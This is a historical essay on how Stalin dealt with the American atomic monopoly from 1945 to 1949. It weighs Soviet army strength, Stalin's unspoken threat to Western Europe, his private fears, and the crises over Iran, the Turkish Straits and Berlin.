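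Evangelista's argument is strongest against the possibility of a surprise attack. An army with so many empty units would have needed days or weeks to call up its reservists, and Western intelligence would probably have noticed. His critics are more convincing about what the army could have done a month later. Paul Avey concludes in *The Soviet Union versus the United States* that any American overestimate of Soviet strength was too small to matter, because the Western forces were too weak to defend Europe either way. He quotes the historian Victor Gobarev, who finds that during the Berlin blockade Soviet forces were considerably superior to Western forces, both in Germany and in Europe as a whole.

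To hold Western Europe hostage, Stalin needed about a month to mobilise after the first bombs fell. He could probably have had that month in 1948, because the Americans planned to spread their attack over about thirty days and most Soviet troops would have been outside the target cities. Isby argues that Stalin could rely on mobilisation because no enemy could yet disrupt it with large numbers of nuclear weapons, as both sides would later expect. But reservists travel by rail through large cities, and the American stockpile grew from about 50 bombs in mid-1948 to 170 a year later. Stalin's threat to Western Europe was therefore becoming less reliable towards the end of the atomic monopoly, even though the Red Army was not getting weaker.

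What the Americans believed also mattered a great deal. A president who had read NSC 20/4 would have expected to lose Europe, no matter how many Soviet divisions were empty. If Evangelista is right, American intelligence overstated Stalin's ability to hold Western Europe hostage, so he did not have to bluff.

### What the Soviet army planned to do

Stalin could have had the capability to conquer Western Europe without planning to invade or ever mentioning that he could. A capability is what an army could do if its government gave the order, while an intention is what the government plans to order. In a spoken threat, a government tells the other side what will happen if it does or does not do something.

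The most direct evidence about Soviet ground plans is the 1946–1947 war plan for the occupation forces in Germany, which the Soviets published in 1989. The plan made these troops a "blocking army", ready within five days to meet an Allied attack on the Soviet zone. They would hold off the attack while reinforcements arrived from the Soviet Union and filled understrength units. Isby counts 29 Soviet divisions in the four groups of forces furthest forward, including those in Germany and Austria. Gobarev, who worked in Russian archives, found that in 1948 the Soviet force in Germany was not ready to attack at short notice "because it had not been assigned such a task".

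This plan does not show that the Soviet army was purely defensive. Isby points out that the plan covered only the first stage of a war, and that Soviet commanders had plenty of practice in switching from defence to attack. At Kursk in 1943 they let the Germans attack first, wore them down and then launched a powerful offensive. Before the attack on Japan in August 1945, Stalin's generals took about three months to turn Far Eastern forces arranged for defence into an invasion force. The plan's publication in 1989 also calls for some caution, because Mikhail Gorbachev's government was then promoting a defensive military doctrine and could use a defensive past to support it.

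Yüksel (2023) takes the opposite view of Soviet planning, writing in *The continuity and discontinuity of fundamental military concepts in Russian military thought* that from 1945 until the early 1980s Soviet planners were strictly committed to taking the offensive from the first moments of a war. This generalisation covers nearly four decades and may well be right for most of them, but for 1946 and 1947 an actual plan for the troops who would have had to attack is better evidence. Soviet planning did become more offensive after the Berlin crisis and Stalin's quarrel with Yugoslavia in 1948, when the Soviets brought two of their armies in Germany back up to strength.

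American intelligence did not think Stalin was about to invade. In NSC 20/4, the National Security Council judged that the Soviet government was probably not planning any deliberate armed action that would involve the United States. The Council worried more about an incident between troops in direct contact, or about one side misjudging how far it could push the other. The CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* reached much the same conclusion in 1950, after the Soviet test, though the intelligence offices of the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force dissented on various grounds.

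Stalin's own remarks point to a longer timetable. In April 1945 he told a group of Yugoslav communists that the Soviet Union would recover in fifteen or twenty years, "and then we'll have another go at it". The remark was belligerent, but it was not a plan to march to the Channel in 1948.

Western Europe could have served as a hostage even if Stalin did not want to invade it. He only needed the Americans to think that he would send his army west if they bombed the Soviet Union. That was easy to believe, because he would already have been in a full-scale war with them and would have had much less to lose by taking Western Europe.

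### A threat that Stalin left unspoken

Neither Avey nor Isby quotes Stalin telling the Americans that he would seize Western Europe if they used the bomb. The phrase about holding Europe "hostage" is Isby's own, from 1991. Stalin told Hugh Baillie in 1946 how many divisions he had in Europe, but he presented the number as a reduction. Molotov told the United Nations that atomic bombs might be met by atomic bombs and something else, but he did not say what else. Some listeners may have thought of tanks, but he could as easily have meant a new weapon.

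Soviet officials privately came closer to an open threat in 1948, when the Americans and their allies were setting up a West German state. They spoke of a "danger of war" and asked whether the United States realised that it was skating on very thin ice. The warning was about Germany and did not mention the bomb, and the officials did not say what the Soviet army would do if war broke out.

Large exercises were another way to make the point without stating it. Isby describes how the Soviet army massed troops for training along borders where this would give Moscow leverage. It did so near Turkey in March 1946 and near Czechoslovakia in February 1948, the month the communists took power there. Soviet aircraft also held "air exercises" in Germany during the Berlin airlift. An exercise lets a government show what its army can do while truthfully calling it training. But most of these exercises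 put pressure on a weaker neighbour, and it would be a stretch to read them as a message to Washington about atomic war.

Much of the publicity about the Red Army's strength came from Western officials. In March 1948, when the Soviet Union announced that it was discharging all but its two youngest classes of conscripts, a US Army spokesman replied that its army would still be "far larger" than the American one. General Carl Spaatz, the chief of staff of the Air Force, said that the Soviet Union had 14,000 first-line combat aircraft, about three times as many as the United States. According to the *Ashburton Guardian*'s *Russian Army's Strength* (1948), the State Department called the discharge routine because a new class was coming in as the old one left. Six years later Lord Ismay, the secretary general of NATO, was still telling the public in *Report on the Soviet armed forces* (1954) that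 the Soviet army had stayed at about 175 divisions since 1947. Officials like these wanted voters to pay for larger forces, so they had a reason to emphasise Soviet strength.

Stalin had good reasons not to make the threat himself. Openly threatening to occupy France would have frightened French voters into supporting an alliance with the Americans and embarrassed the French Communist Party, which he wanted to keep respectable. It would also have contradicted his campaign against atomic weapons, which presented the Soviet Union as the peaceful side. And it would have fit badly with his claim that the bomb frightened only people with weak nerves, because announcing how he would respond to an atomic attack meant admitting that he was thinking about one.

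Because the threat was unspoken, the Americans could not know exactly what would bring the Red Army west. They might have concluded that a few bombs on a remote Soviet base would not do so, or that any bomb would. Stalin presumably did not mind the uncertainty, because it would force an American president to avoid any attack that might provoke an invasion.

It is harder to say whether Stalin thought of his army as holding Western Europe hostage. He had other reasons to keep thirty divisions in Eastern Europe: they kept communist governments in power, guarded the route by which Germany had invaded, and gave him a say in Germany's future. He would probably have wanted most of them there even if nobody had invented the atomic bomb. The threat to Western Europe may have been mainly a by-product of these aims, and American planners may have understood it at least as clearly as he did.

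### Why a strong army could also invite the bomb

The threat to Western Europe had a serious weakness as a deterrent, because a Soviet invasion would have given the Americans their strongest reason to use atomic bombs. They had no other way to stop one, and their planners turned to the bomb because the Red Army was so much stronger than the forces facing it. In 1948 Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, noted some doubt about whether atomic weapons would be available in a war. The State Department replied that it knew of no opinion in the government that would justify ceasing to plan on their use. Truman told his secretary of defense that he prayed he would never have to decide to use the bomb again, but that nobody need doubt he would if it became necessary.

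The problem can be put in terms of a president's choice. Suppose that an atomic attack on the Soviet Union is worth B to the United States. Using the bomb costs C, which includes the moral horror of it and the damage to relations with allies. Western Europe is worth E, and q is the chance that the Red Army will take it in reply. If the Red Army is sitting quietly in its barracks, the attack is worth

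B − C − qE.

Now suppose that the Red Army is already advancing and will take Europe whatever the president does. He has no hostage left to protect, so the attack is worth

B − C.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that B is 10, C is 4, E is 30 and q is 80%. Attacking a Soviet Union that has not invaded is then worth 10 − 4 − 24 = −18, so the president does not attack. Once the invasion has begun, the same attack is worth 10 − 4 = 6, so he orders it. In practice the change would be larger. The bombs might now slow the invaders or help win Europe back, which would raise B, and the allies would object much less to bombing a country that was invading them, which would lower C.

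This also shows how much the argument over Soviet strength matters, because a weaker army means a lower q. In the example, attacking a quiet Soviet Union becomes worthwhile only when q falls below 20%. An American who accepted everything Evangelista said about empty divisions could still have put the chance of losing Europe at one in three or one in two, given how few Western troops were defending it. So Western Europe would have been a fairly good hostage even if the Red Army was considerably weaker than the Americans thought.

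So Stalin's army could discourage an American attack only as long as he did not use it. If he used it, or seemed about to, he would lose that protection and bring on the bombing he wanted to avoid. The Americans relied on the same fear. In 1947 Senator Henry Cabot Lodge told his colleagues that the Russians had about 35 divisions against less than one American division. He thought "the fear of the American potential" kept the Russians out. Each side threatened something the other could not bear to lose, the Americans with their bombers and the Soviets with their tanks, and neither could attack without losing what it wanted to protect.

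Avey argues in *The Soviet Union versus the United States* that a country with a strong army and no bomb has to be careful in a crisis, because the more dangerous it looks, the more its rival stands to gain by using atomic weapons against it. During the Berlin blockade, the Soviet leaders took several steps that made them look less dangerous. They chose a city deep inside their own zone, so they could pressure the Americans without crossing into Western territory. They had also tried smaller restrictions on traffic for months beforehand to see how the Americans would react. They moved some troops at the start of the crisis, but American intelligence found no sign of preparations for a wider war and took this as a reason for calm.

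Stalin's officers even kept staffing the Berlin Air Safety Center, where they helped Western controllers manage the flights that were defeating the blockade. They could have badly harmed the airlift without firing a shot by jamming the radars. Stalin may have had other reasons for holding back, and Avey admits that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed the bomb in their decisions about Berlin. But this restraint is what one would expect if Stalin understood that his army protected him best when he barely used it.

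## Was Stalin afraid in private?

Stalin's restraint over Berlin suggests that he feared the bomb, yet he privately assured foreign communist leaders that there was little to fear. He may have believed what he told Werth in 1946, that atomic bombs could not decide a war. Or he may have been frightened and hidden it from his allies as well as from the Americans.

### "Not atomic bombs, but armies"

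The best evidence that Stalin believed his own public line comes from a conversation on 14 November 1945, ten months before the Werth interview, with the Polish communist leader Wladyslaw Gomulka and his colleague Hilary Minc. According to *Gomulka's Memorandum of a Conversation with Stalin* (1945), Stalin said there would be no war and that rumours of one were "rubbish". He said agitation for peace had disarmed the Western armies, and their soldiers would not fight the Soviet Union. He added, "Not atomic bombs, but armies decide about the war". He claimed that British and American agents were spreading the rumours to make Moscow yield over Japan, the Balkans and reparations, and to separate it from allies such as Poland.

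This was a reasonable opinion in late 1945, when the Americans had only a handful of bombs. Paul Avey points out in *The Soviet Union versus the United States* that an American atomic offensive before 1949 would have been no more destructive than the German invasion of 1941. A ruler who had survived that invasion could sincerely believe that losing a few cities would not make him surrender. American planners reached much the same conclusion.

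The document seems to be sound. Werblan, Paczkowski and Persak, in *New Evidence on Poland in the Early Cold War*, trace it to Gomulka's private papers and think he probably wrote it himself after the meeting. It records what Stalin said and leaves out Gomulka's side, as his notes usually did. Somebody later wrote "third quarter of 1945" on it by hand, but that date is wrong because Stalin discussed a planned ministry for Poland's new western territories, and the Poles only came up with that plan in October.

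Stalin wrote a second account of the meeting, a summary he sent to Molotov for the inner circle. The Wilson Center published it as *Meeting of J.V. Stalin with V. Gomulka and G. Mintz* (1945). The two accounts agree on many details. In both, Stalin tells the Poles to take American loans only without conditions, to hold elections by the spring of 1946, and to present their party as a new one with no ties to the pre-war Polish communists. But Stalin's summary does not mention atomic bombs or the chance of war. He wrote that the rest of the discussion had been about seed grain and railway transport.

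Gomulka is unlikely to have invented the passage, since he had no obvious reason to make up remarks about the bomb for his own files. Stalin may have omitted it because he was summarising his answers to the Poles' questions, and his closest colleagues presumably already knew his opinion of war. Still, only Gomulka recorded the remark.

Stalin's motive is a bigger problem. He spent much of the meeting trying to embolden Gomulka, telling him that his party was behaving "as if you were sitting in the dock". A Polish communist who expected a war, or who thought the American bomb outweighed the Red Army, might have started to make terms with his opponents. Gomulka also personally depended on the Red Army. Stalin told him that Soviet troops were staying in Poland because of its domestic situation, to keep the Polish communists from being killed. Stalin therefore had good reason to tell Gomulka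 that armies decide wars, whether or not he believed it.

Stalin was not always reliable in such conversations. At the same meeting he said that the British had murdered General Sikorski, Poland's wartime leader, by arranging a plane crash, and had tried three times to kill Tito, the Yugoslav communist leader. Less than four weeks later he sent his colleagues the cable forbidding them to "betray uncertainty" in dealing with the Americans and British. He may already have been following that rule with Gomulka.

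### The message to Mao

Stalin sounded even bolder in October 1950. North Korea had invaded South Korea in June with his approval, the United States had intervened, and the North Korean army was now close to collapse. Stalin asked Mao Zedong, whose communists had taken power in China a year earlier, to send at least five or six divisions. Mao refused at first, partly because he did not want to draw the Soviet Union into a war.

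Stalin's reply survives because he copied it, under the alias Feng Xi, for the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung in *Letter from Feng Xi (Stalin) to Kim Il Sung (via Shtytkov)* (1950). He admitted that the Americans might enter a big war for prestige, and that this would drag in China and then the Soviet Union, which had signed a defence treaty with China that February. "Should we fear this?" he asked. "In my opinion, we should not". He reasoned that the two countries together would be stronger than the United States and Britain. If war was inevitable, he wrote, it should come now, before Japan had rearmed as an American ally.

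Stalin's letter supports the idea that he thought little of the bomb. When he added up the strength of the two sides, he counted armies and allies but left out atomic weapons, although the Americans had about three hundred by then. The letter also wasn't propaganda, since he told his ambassador in North Korea, Terentii Shtykov, to let Kim copy it by hand but not to give him the original.

Some cables from that month are disputed because the Chinese and Russian versions of Mao's 2 October message differ on whether he had already decided to fight. The Moscow Times' *Archives Show Stalin Urged Mao to Risk World War* reports that the scholar Alexandre Mansurov considers it "highly unlikely" that the Russian documents are fakes.

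But Stalin may not have been candid even in a secret letter, because he wanted Chinese soldiers to save North Korea so that Soviet soldiers would not have to. In *Should We Fear This?*, the historian Kathryn Weathersby (2002) calls the letter "bravado", meant to coax Mao into an intervention that Stalin did not expect to cause a world war. Stalin also wrote it thirteen months after the first Soviet atomic test, so it is poor evidence of what he had felt when only the Americans had the bomb.

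Mao's answer reached Stalin on 7 October in a telegram from the Soviet ambassador in Beijing, Roshchin (1950), *Ciphered Telegram No. 25348, Roshchin to Filippov [Stalin]*. Mao agreed that if there was to be a war, it should come now. He was willing to send nine divisions, though not immediately, but he was very worried about air attack. The Americans had about a thousand aircraft in Korea and the Chinese had none, and he feared that bombing would wreck Chinese industry and turn people against his government. He wanted Soviet help to protect his troops and cities such as Shanghai and Beijing. Mao didn't mention atomic bombs either.

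The senior Chinese leaders Zhou Enlai and Lin Biao then travelled to the Soviet Union and explained that their troops were not ready. Stalin did not offer to send his own army instead. In a cable of 12 October (Wilson Center, *Cable, 8th Directorate of the USSR Armed Forces General Staff*, 1950), he advised Kim to begin evacuating Pyongyang, his capital, and make a fighting retreat to the north. He said the Chinese could not help for six months, and by then the Americans would have occupied Korea. Weathersby quotes a blunter message dated the next day, in which Stalin called further resistance "hopeless" and told Kim to prepare for a total evacuation to China or the Soviet Union.

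Shtykov (1950) reported in *Ciphered Telegram, Shtykov to Feng Xi (Stalin)* that the advice to evacuate surprised Kim and his foreign minister. Kim said it was very hard for them but that they would follow it. By then Mao had changed his mind again, and Stalin had already asked Kim to postpone the evacuation in a second message, *Ciphered Telegram from Feng Xi (Stalin) to Kim Il Sung (via Shtykov)* (1950).

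Stalin advised abandoning North Korea only about a week after his letter to Mao. If he had really thought a world war was nothing to fear, and better fought now than later, he could have sent Soviet divisions. Instead he was prepared to let American troops reach the Soviet border. When the Chinese entered the war, he sent aircraft and tanks to China, but their crews, who had to wear Chinese uniforms, were at first allowed only to train Chinese troops. From November he let Soviet fighters protect Chinese bases and the bridges over the Yalu River, on the Korean border, but forbade them to chase American planes over enemy-held territory, in case the Americans captured a pilot and proved that the Soviets were fighting.

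Stalin was clearly anxious to avoid a war with the United States, but this doesn't show that he feared the atomic bomb in particular. In August 1949, a few weeks before the Soviet atomic test, he ordered officials to dismantle a Soviet naval base in North Korea to avoid being drawn into a Korean war. He was just as careful in October 1950, after the test. In an interview for American RadioWorks' *Stalin's Fear of America*, Weathersby says that Stalin was "extremely worried" about war with the United States in 1949. She attributes this to his narrow escape from defeat in 1941 and to the enormous American economy, which the war had left undamaged, and both reasons would have applied without the bomb.

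The Korean documents contain one sign that Stalin took atomic weapons seriously. In April 1950, he explained to Kim why the Americans would probably stay out of a war in Korea. One reason, according to a Communist Party summary that Weathersby quotes in full, was that the Soviet Union now had the atomic bomb. Stalin evidently expected a few Soviet bombs to make Washington more cautious, so he probably saw the much larger American arsenal as a reason to be cautious himself.

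### Remarks that sound like fear

Other remarks suggest that the bomb did worry him. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* quotes him calling it a "powerful thing, pow-er-ful". In October 1942 he reportedly scolded scientists who wanted to ask President Roosevelt about the American project. He said they were politically naive if they thought the Americans would share information about weapons that would "dominate the world in the future". After Hiroshima he told his scientists to build a bomb because it would "remove the great danger from us".

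Stalin's private remarks are not equally good evidence of fear. He certainly wanted the bomb, so he may have called it powerful because he admired it. When he spoke of a "great danger", he was asking his scientists for an enormous effort, so he had a reason to exaggerate. He had a reason to play down the danger to Gomulka, whom he wanted to calm down.

After the Soviet test in August 1949, Stalin remarked that if the bomb had come a year or eighteen months later, "we perhaps would have gotten it 'tested' against ourselves". The remark is somewhat more credible because he no longer needed to hurry anybody. But he may have wanted the bomb's builders to feel that they had saved the country, and he had said for years that no war was coming soon. Those earlier statements are compatible with the remark if he thought the danger was growing. The American stockpile had more than tripled in the year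 before the test, so even if he was calm in 1946, he might have had more reason to worry by 1949.

In 1950 Stalin expressed concern that even "a few" atomic bombs could destroy Moscow. This remark is harder to dismiss, because it contradicts his show of indifference and it is difficult to see whom it could have encouraged. That same year he told Mao not to fear a world war, so the remark is another reason to doubt that he was being frank with Mao. It is weaker evidence of how he felt in 1946, when the Americans had nine bombs and few aircraft to carry them.

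Andrei Gromyko, who recalled the General Staff's worry about ten or fifteen American bombs, also said that its officers "had their heads in their hands" and that "the Kremlin and General Staff were nervous". He was senior enough to know, but he was recalling this decades later and described the officers' mood more than Stalin's. It is also a general staff's job to worry about new weapons. As a loyal Soviet official, Gromyko might have wanted to portray his country as the threatened side in the Cold War, but the admission was not very flattering and contradicted what Soviet leaders had claimed at the time.

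### Preparing for an atomic attack

Stalin's spending is a better guide to whether he was afraid than his words, because he reassured people when he wanted them steady and alarmed them when he wanted them to work faster. This is especially true of spending he did not intend the Americans to see.

On 30 June 1948, six days after the Soviets cut the land routes to Berlin, the Politburo (the Communist Party's highest committee) approved new anti-aircraft forces, with particular attention to Moscow. Victor Gobarev, quoted in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, thinks Soviet leaders probably feared an American atomic attack if the crisis got worse. More likely, they were thinking about what their own blockade might lead to. They were not reacting to the B-29s, because Washington had not yet announced that it was sending them.

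Soviet officers had been planning for atomic attack well before Berlin. Their military plans for late 1946 and early 1947 included repelling an air attack, "including one with the possible use of atomic weapons", so they had orders to prepare for atomic bombing within months after Stalin told Werth that such bombs were meant for the weak-nerved. Also in 1946, Major General G. I. Pokrovskii listed uses for atomic bombs, including destroying underground installations, large dams, heavy warships and important transport junctions.

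Over the next few years the Soviet military improved its interceptor aircraft and early-warning radars, acquired more and better anti-aircraft guns, and began research on anti-aircraft missiles. The government also took civil defence measures. All this was expensive for a country still rebuilding from the war and already paying for a crash programme to build its own bomb. If Stalin had thought the bomb was useful only for frightening people, he could have saved money by not preparing defences against it.

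The Soviet Union had reason to want radar and better air defences even without an atomic threat. It had just fought Germany, and American bombers had burned down much of urban Japan with ordinary bombs. Generals also plan for attacks that they consider unlikely. Avey concedes that the Soviets would have taken some of these steps anyway, but thinks the atomic bomb made them more urgent.

The focus on Moscow is more revealing, because atomic bombs make air defence much harder. Against ordinary bombers, a defender who shoots down one aircraft in ten on every raid may do quite well, since the attacker has to come back many times and soon runs short of crews. Against atomic bombers, the same defender lets nine aircraft through, and each of them may wreck a large part of a city. A country with limited resources might then sensibly concentrate on protecting a few vital places, starting with the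 capital. (Stalin could have put Moscow first for other reasons, of course, since he governed from there.)

The small American stockpile was also less comforting than it looked. Soviet forces could not interrupt production in the United States, so the Americans could have kept building bombs throughout a war. The Soviet Union might have survived the first few dozen and then faced many more.

### An unlikely war that would probably be atomic

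Much of the seemingly contradictory evidence is consistent if Stalin thought an unprovoked American attack was unlikely but expected the Americans to use atomic bombs if a war started for some other reason. He could then have honestly told Gomulka that no war was coming and that bombs alone could not win one, while paying for radars in case war did come.

There is fairly good evidence about both Stalin's private view of the risk of war and the American atomic threat. In 1949 he said that "America is less ready to attack than the USSR [is] to repulse an attack". His personal representative in China from 1948 to 1950 later recalled that Stalin judged the balance of forces soberly and tried to avoid any complication that might lead to a new world war. Official Russian histories of intelligence refer to American plans from September 1945 for an atomic war with the Soviet Union as the main enemy.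 General Kenney's published remarks, which the Soviet embassy had protested about, also pointed to such plans.

Avey argues in *The Soviet Union versus the United States* that Stalin belittled the bomb in public to make the Americans doubt its usefulness, not because he despised it in private. He thinks the small size of the American arsenal helped convince Stalin that there would be no sudden attack, but that Stalin still feared what the Americans would do with it in a war. David Holloway's view is similar. He calls defence against atomic attack "a central focus of Stalin's military policy" and concludes that the American monopoly probably made the Soviet Union "more restrained in its use of force".

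Vladislav Zubok puts more weight on Stalin's fear. He writes that Soviet nuclear scientists agreed with Stalin that the American atomic monopoly was "a terrible danger ...". But he also thinks Stalin felt confident that he could control the amount of force around West Berlin well enough to avoid a war. He and Constantine Pleshakov argue that Stalin would rather risk a confrontation with the only country that had the bomb than accept the division of Germany.

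If Vojtech Mastny is right about how well Soviet intelligence understood American strength, Stalin had some evidence for his confidence that the Americans would not attack. Mastny also argues that the Soviets left the air corridors to Berlin open because closing them might have led to a military clash, which Soviet fighters would have had to start. That suggests a fear of war, though not necessarily of the bomb. Radchenko emphasizes status as Stalin's reason for wanting the bomb, which gives fear of it a smaller role.

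Historians can disagree about this because there is so little direct evidence from the Berlin crisis. Avey relies largely on showing that Soviet behaviour fits his argument, but Stalin might have behaved the same way if he had feared only another long war against a much richer country. The best reasons to think that the bomb itself added to his fear are the plans of 1946 and 1947, in which his officers prepared specifically for atomic attack, and his later worry about what a few bombs could do to Moscow. It is impossible to say how much the bomb added, and Stalin may never have separated the two fears, since he expected any war with the United States to be atomic.

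## Did the show of indifference work?

No American president demanded anything from Stalin under threat of atomic attack while the United States had its atomic monopoly. That looks like a success for his show of indifference, but success could mean several things. The show may have discouraged the Americans from making such a demand, kept the Soviet leaders from giving something up because of the bomb, or helped them get what they wanted after the war. The last of these is a much harder test to meet.

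### Did anyone make an atomic demand?

Apparently nobody explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with the bomb. Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Truman did not, although the bomb could affect a dispute without anyone mentioning it. Byrnes came closest when he joked about having the bomb in his hip pocket, but Molotov had started the joke.

Truman later claimed that he had forced Stalin out of Iran with an ultimatum. Soviet and British troops had occupied Iran during the war, and a treaty of January 1942 required them to leave within six months of the war's end, by 2 March 1946. Soviet troops stayed in the north, where Moscow was backing a separatist movement in the province of Azerbaijan. Iran took the matter to the new United Nations. On 24 March Moscow announced a withdrawal, and the last troops had left by early May.

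Truman told his story at a news conference in April 1952, while defending his seizure of the steel industry. According to the Truman Library (1952) transcript, he said that he had sent Stalin a message to get out of Persia (Iran), "And he got out." He refused to release the message and could not remember how many days he had given Stalin. He said he had sent it before the Potsdam Conference, until his press secretary told him that this could not be right. Later that day a White House spokesman said that the United States had sent a diplomatic note, which reached Moscow on 6 March 1946, and not a formal ultimatum. In the note, Byrnes told Molotov that the United States "can not remain indifferent" and expressed the "earnest hope" that Soviet troops would leave at once.

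Thorpe (1978), in *Truman's Ultimatum to Stalin on the 1946 Azerbaijan Crisis*, calls the ultimatum a myth and traces how it grew. In his 1956 memoirs, Truman wrote that after the March note he had told Byrnes to send Stalin a separate, blunt message. A year later he said he had let Stalin know that American ground, sea and air forces were preparing to move. In 1960 he told reporters that Averell Harriman had been supposed to deliver the message in person. Harriman replied that he had been on his way home through the Far East that month and could not recall any ultimatum. George Kennan, who was running the Moscow embassy in Harriman's place, did not remember one either. State Department historians found no trace of it in their own files or the Defense Department's. Thorpe thinks Truman may have confused putting American troops on alert with telling Stalin about it.

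None of these versions involves the atomic bomb. That detail comes from Senator Henry Jackson, who said during a later crisis over Iran that he had heard it from Truman. In Jackson's account, which appears in Time's *Good Old Days*, Truman summoned Andrei Gromyko to the White House, gave the Soviets 48 hours to leave and threatened to drop the bomb on them, and "They moved in 24 hours." They actually took several weeks. Truman was also boasting about standing up to Stalin when he told his own versions, so he is unlikely to have left out something as impressive as an atomic threat.

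### Bargaining before and after Hiroshima

Stalin became more difficult to deal with after Hiroshima, although some Americans had hoped the bomb would make him easier. In the last days of the Potsdam Conference, just before the bombing, he had accepted an American package that gave him less in German reparations than he wanted but let Poland administer the German land it had taken over. Ten days after the bombing, he asked for half of Hokkaido, which the Allies had not promised him at Yalta. The next month he let the London conference fail. Holloway told American Experience that Stalin thought a single concession would show that atomic diplomacy was working and bring more demands.

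Stalin's aims changed much less than his manner. He had told Churchill during the war that Germany might recover and start another war fairly soon, and he continued trying to keep Germany weak or open to Soviet influence. In both 1945 and 1946, he also asked Turkey for control of the Turkish Straits, the only sea route out of the Black Sea.

Comparing Stalin's diplomacy at Potsdam with his diplomacy after Hiroshima doesn't isolate the bomb's effect. He already knew about the Trinity test when he compromised at Potsdam. The war also ended within days of Hiroshima, so he no longer needed American and British help against a common enemy. He would probably have negotiated harder that autumn even if the Americans had won with ordinary bombs. By December, he was willing to accept the atomic commission and small changes in the Romanian and Bulgarian governments. His stubbornness after Hiroshima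 was real, but it was at its worst for only a few months, and the bomb was one of several reasons for it.

### Hokkaido, Iran and the Turkish Straits

Although Stalin talked tough, he backed away from several disputes with the Americans. When he asked Truman for part of Hokkaido, he wrote that "Russian public opinion would be gravely offended" if Soviet troops had no zone in Japan proper. Truman refused. On 27 August 1945 the Soviet military "categorically" forbade its forces to send any ship or plane towards the island, to avoid conflicts with the Allies. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, the source of these details, treats this as one of many signs of Soviet caution. Stalin had no troops on Hokkaido and no agreement entitling him to put any there, so he gave up something he had hoped for. He also had the gains promised at Yalta to protect.

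Iran fits less well with the view that Stalin yielded nothing, because he withdrew Soviet troops who were already there. He explained why in a letter of 8 May 1946, available from the Wilson Center, to Jafar Pishevari, the leader of the Azerbaijani movement. Stalin wrote that keeping troops in Iran undermined Soviet policy elsewhere, because the British could use it to justify keeping theirs in Egypt or Greece, and the Americans could do the same in China or Iceland. He was abandoning Pishevari, so he had a strong reason to present the retreat as a matter of principle. But he also expected an oil agreement in return. In April he and the Iranian prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, had exchanged friendly telegrams on the success of their talks, which the Wilson Center has also published.

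Iran later went back on the oil agreement, but Stalin did not send the troops back in. Fawcett (2014) writes in *Revisiting the Iranian Crisis of 1946* that the main governments' motives still need more study. On present evidence, embarrassment at the United Nations and the prospect of oil explain the withdrawal fairly well without the bomb. They explain less well why Stalin put up with being cheated afterwards, which may have had more to do with fear of a wider war.

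On 7 August 1946 the Soviet government asked Turkey to revise the treaty governing the Straits, and moved modest forces in the region. Turkey refused with American and British support. That September Stalin belittled the bomb in public, telling Werth that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves. But Moscow soon dropped the matter after a further exchange with Turkey.

Stalin was cautious elsewhere too. From 1945 to 1947 he kept the French and Italian communists in coalition governments and away from revolution. When Greek communists visited Moscow in 1946, neither he nor Molotov would see them. Holloway, quoted in the chapter, explains that encouraging revolution in Europe or Asia would have "created a risk of war with the Western allies".

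The Americans made no atomic demand in any of these cases, so Stalin had none to give way to. If "atomic pressure" also includes his awareness that a war with the Americans would probably be atomic, he may have conceded a lot. He would hardly have announced this, and a rival who knew only his public statements could easily have missed it.

### The Berlin blockade

The Berlin blockade is the best test of Stalin's show of indifference because the Soviet Union deliberately challenged the only country with the bomb, on a matter both sides thought vital, and kept up the challenge for almost a year. When the blockade began, the Soviet Union was a little over a year away from having its own bomb and could have waited for it.

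Events in western Germany convinced Soviet leaders that they could not wait. The Marshall Plan, which the Americans had announced in June 1947, depended on German industry, which in turn needed some kind of German government. At a conference in London that ended in June 1948, the Western powers agreed to create one in their zones. On 18 June they told the Soviets that a new currency was coming. "If we were to lose in Germany", Molotov said on the eve of the blockade, "we would have lost the [last] war." Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the Soviet Union, called the blockade Stalin's "act of survival".

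Soviet officers had been testing the Americans since the spring by restricting trains and harassing traffic. They reported to Moscow that this had dealt "a strong blow at the prestige of the Americans and British". On 19 June they suspended road traffic between western Germany and Berlin, and five days later they also cut the railways and waterways. They wanted either to force the Western powers to negotiate over Germany as a whole or to make the Western position in Berlin impossible. When Western diplomats offered to discuss the currency in exchange for an end to the blockade, Stalin told them on 3 August that the real issue was the planned German government.

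The Americans and British answered the blockade with an airlift, which officials on both sides expected to fail. Soviet fighters could have stopped it, but Stalin left the air corridors open. Soviet officers often announced gunnery practice or formation flying in the corridors, but the dangerous manoeuvres did not take place. The Soviets sometimes shone searchlights at Western pilots, but this never caused a crash. General William Tunner, who commanded the American airlift, called most of what the Soviets did "silly and childish stunts". A Soviet aircraft had collided with a British transport in April, before the full blockade began, but there was no other such collision during the crisis.

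The ground blockade was also far from complete. The Soviets stopped supplies from western Germany, but they let West Berliners trade with the surrounding Soviet zone. In October 1948 an American intelligence office reported that this trade still met "the vast majority" of the needs of people and industry in the Western sectors. The Soviets cracked down later that year but still allowed trade in food and coal. The historian William Stivers thinks the airlift would have failed if Moscow had sealed the city completely, and the Americans would then have had to choose between leaving and using force. Stalin may have had less choice than this suggests, because the Soviet zone profited from the trade and its officials could not have closed every street. Paul Avey, who wrote the chapter, grants this but thinks the officials could have done much more to restrict the trade.

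The American B-29s that flew to Britain in July 1948 made no visible difference to the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Holloway calls their deployment Truman's most overt use of the bomb in support of foreign policy, but the Soviets had set limits on the blockade before the bombers arrived and kept to the same limits afterwards.

In early August, when nobody knew whether the airlift could last, the American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith, found Stalin and Molotov "literally dripping with sweet reasonableness" and anxious for a settlement. But they still wanted the Western powers to postpone the new German government. As the airlift went on, the Soviets had to choose between stopping it by force and giving up. In May 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade in return for another meeting of foreign ministers, and the Western powers went ahead with the West German state. At the meeting, the Soviets accepted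 an obligation to keep road, rail and water transport to Berlin working normally. This gave the Western powers a stronger claim to access than they had before the blockade, when they had struggled to find a legal basis for it.

Stalin lost badly in Berlin, but not to an atomic threat. The Americans made no atomic demand, and they flew in enough food and coal that they did not need to make one. The bomb may still have contributed to his defeat by making escalation more dangerous. Once the airlift was working, he could win only by shooting at aircraft or closing the city, and either might have started a war. Avey believes the bomb helped to deter him, although the direct evidence is thin.

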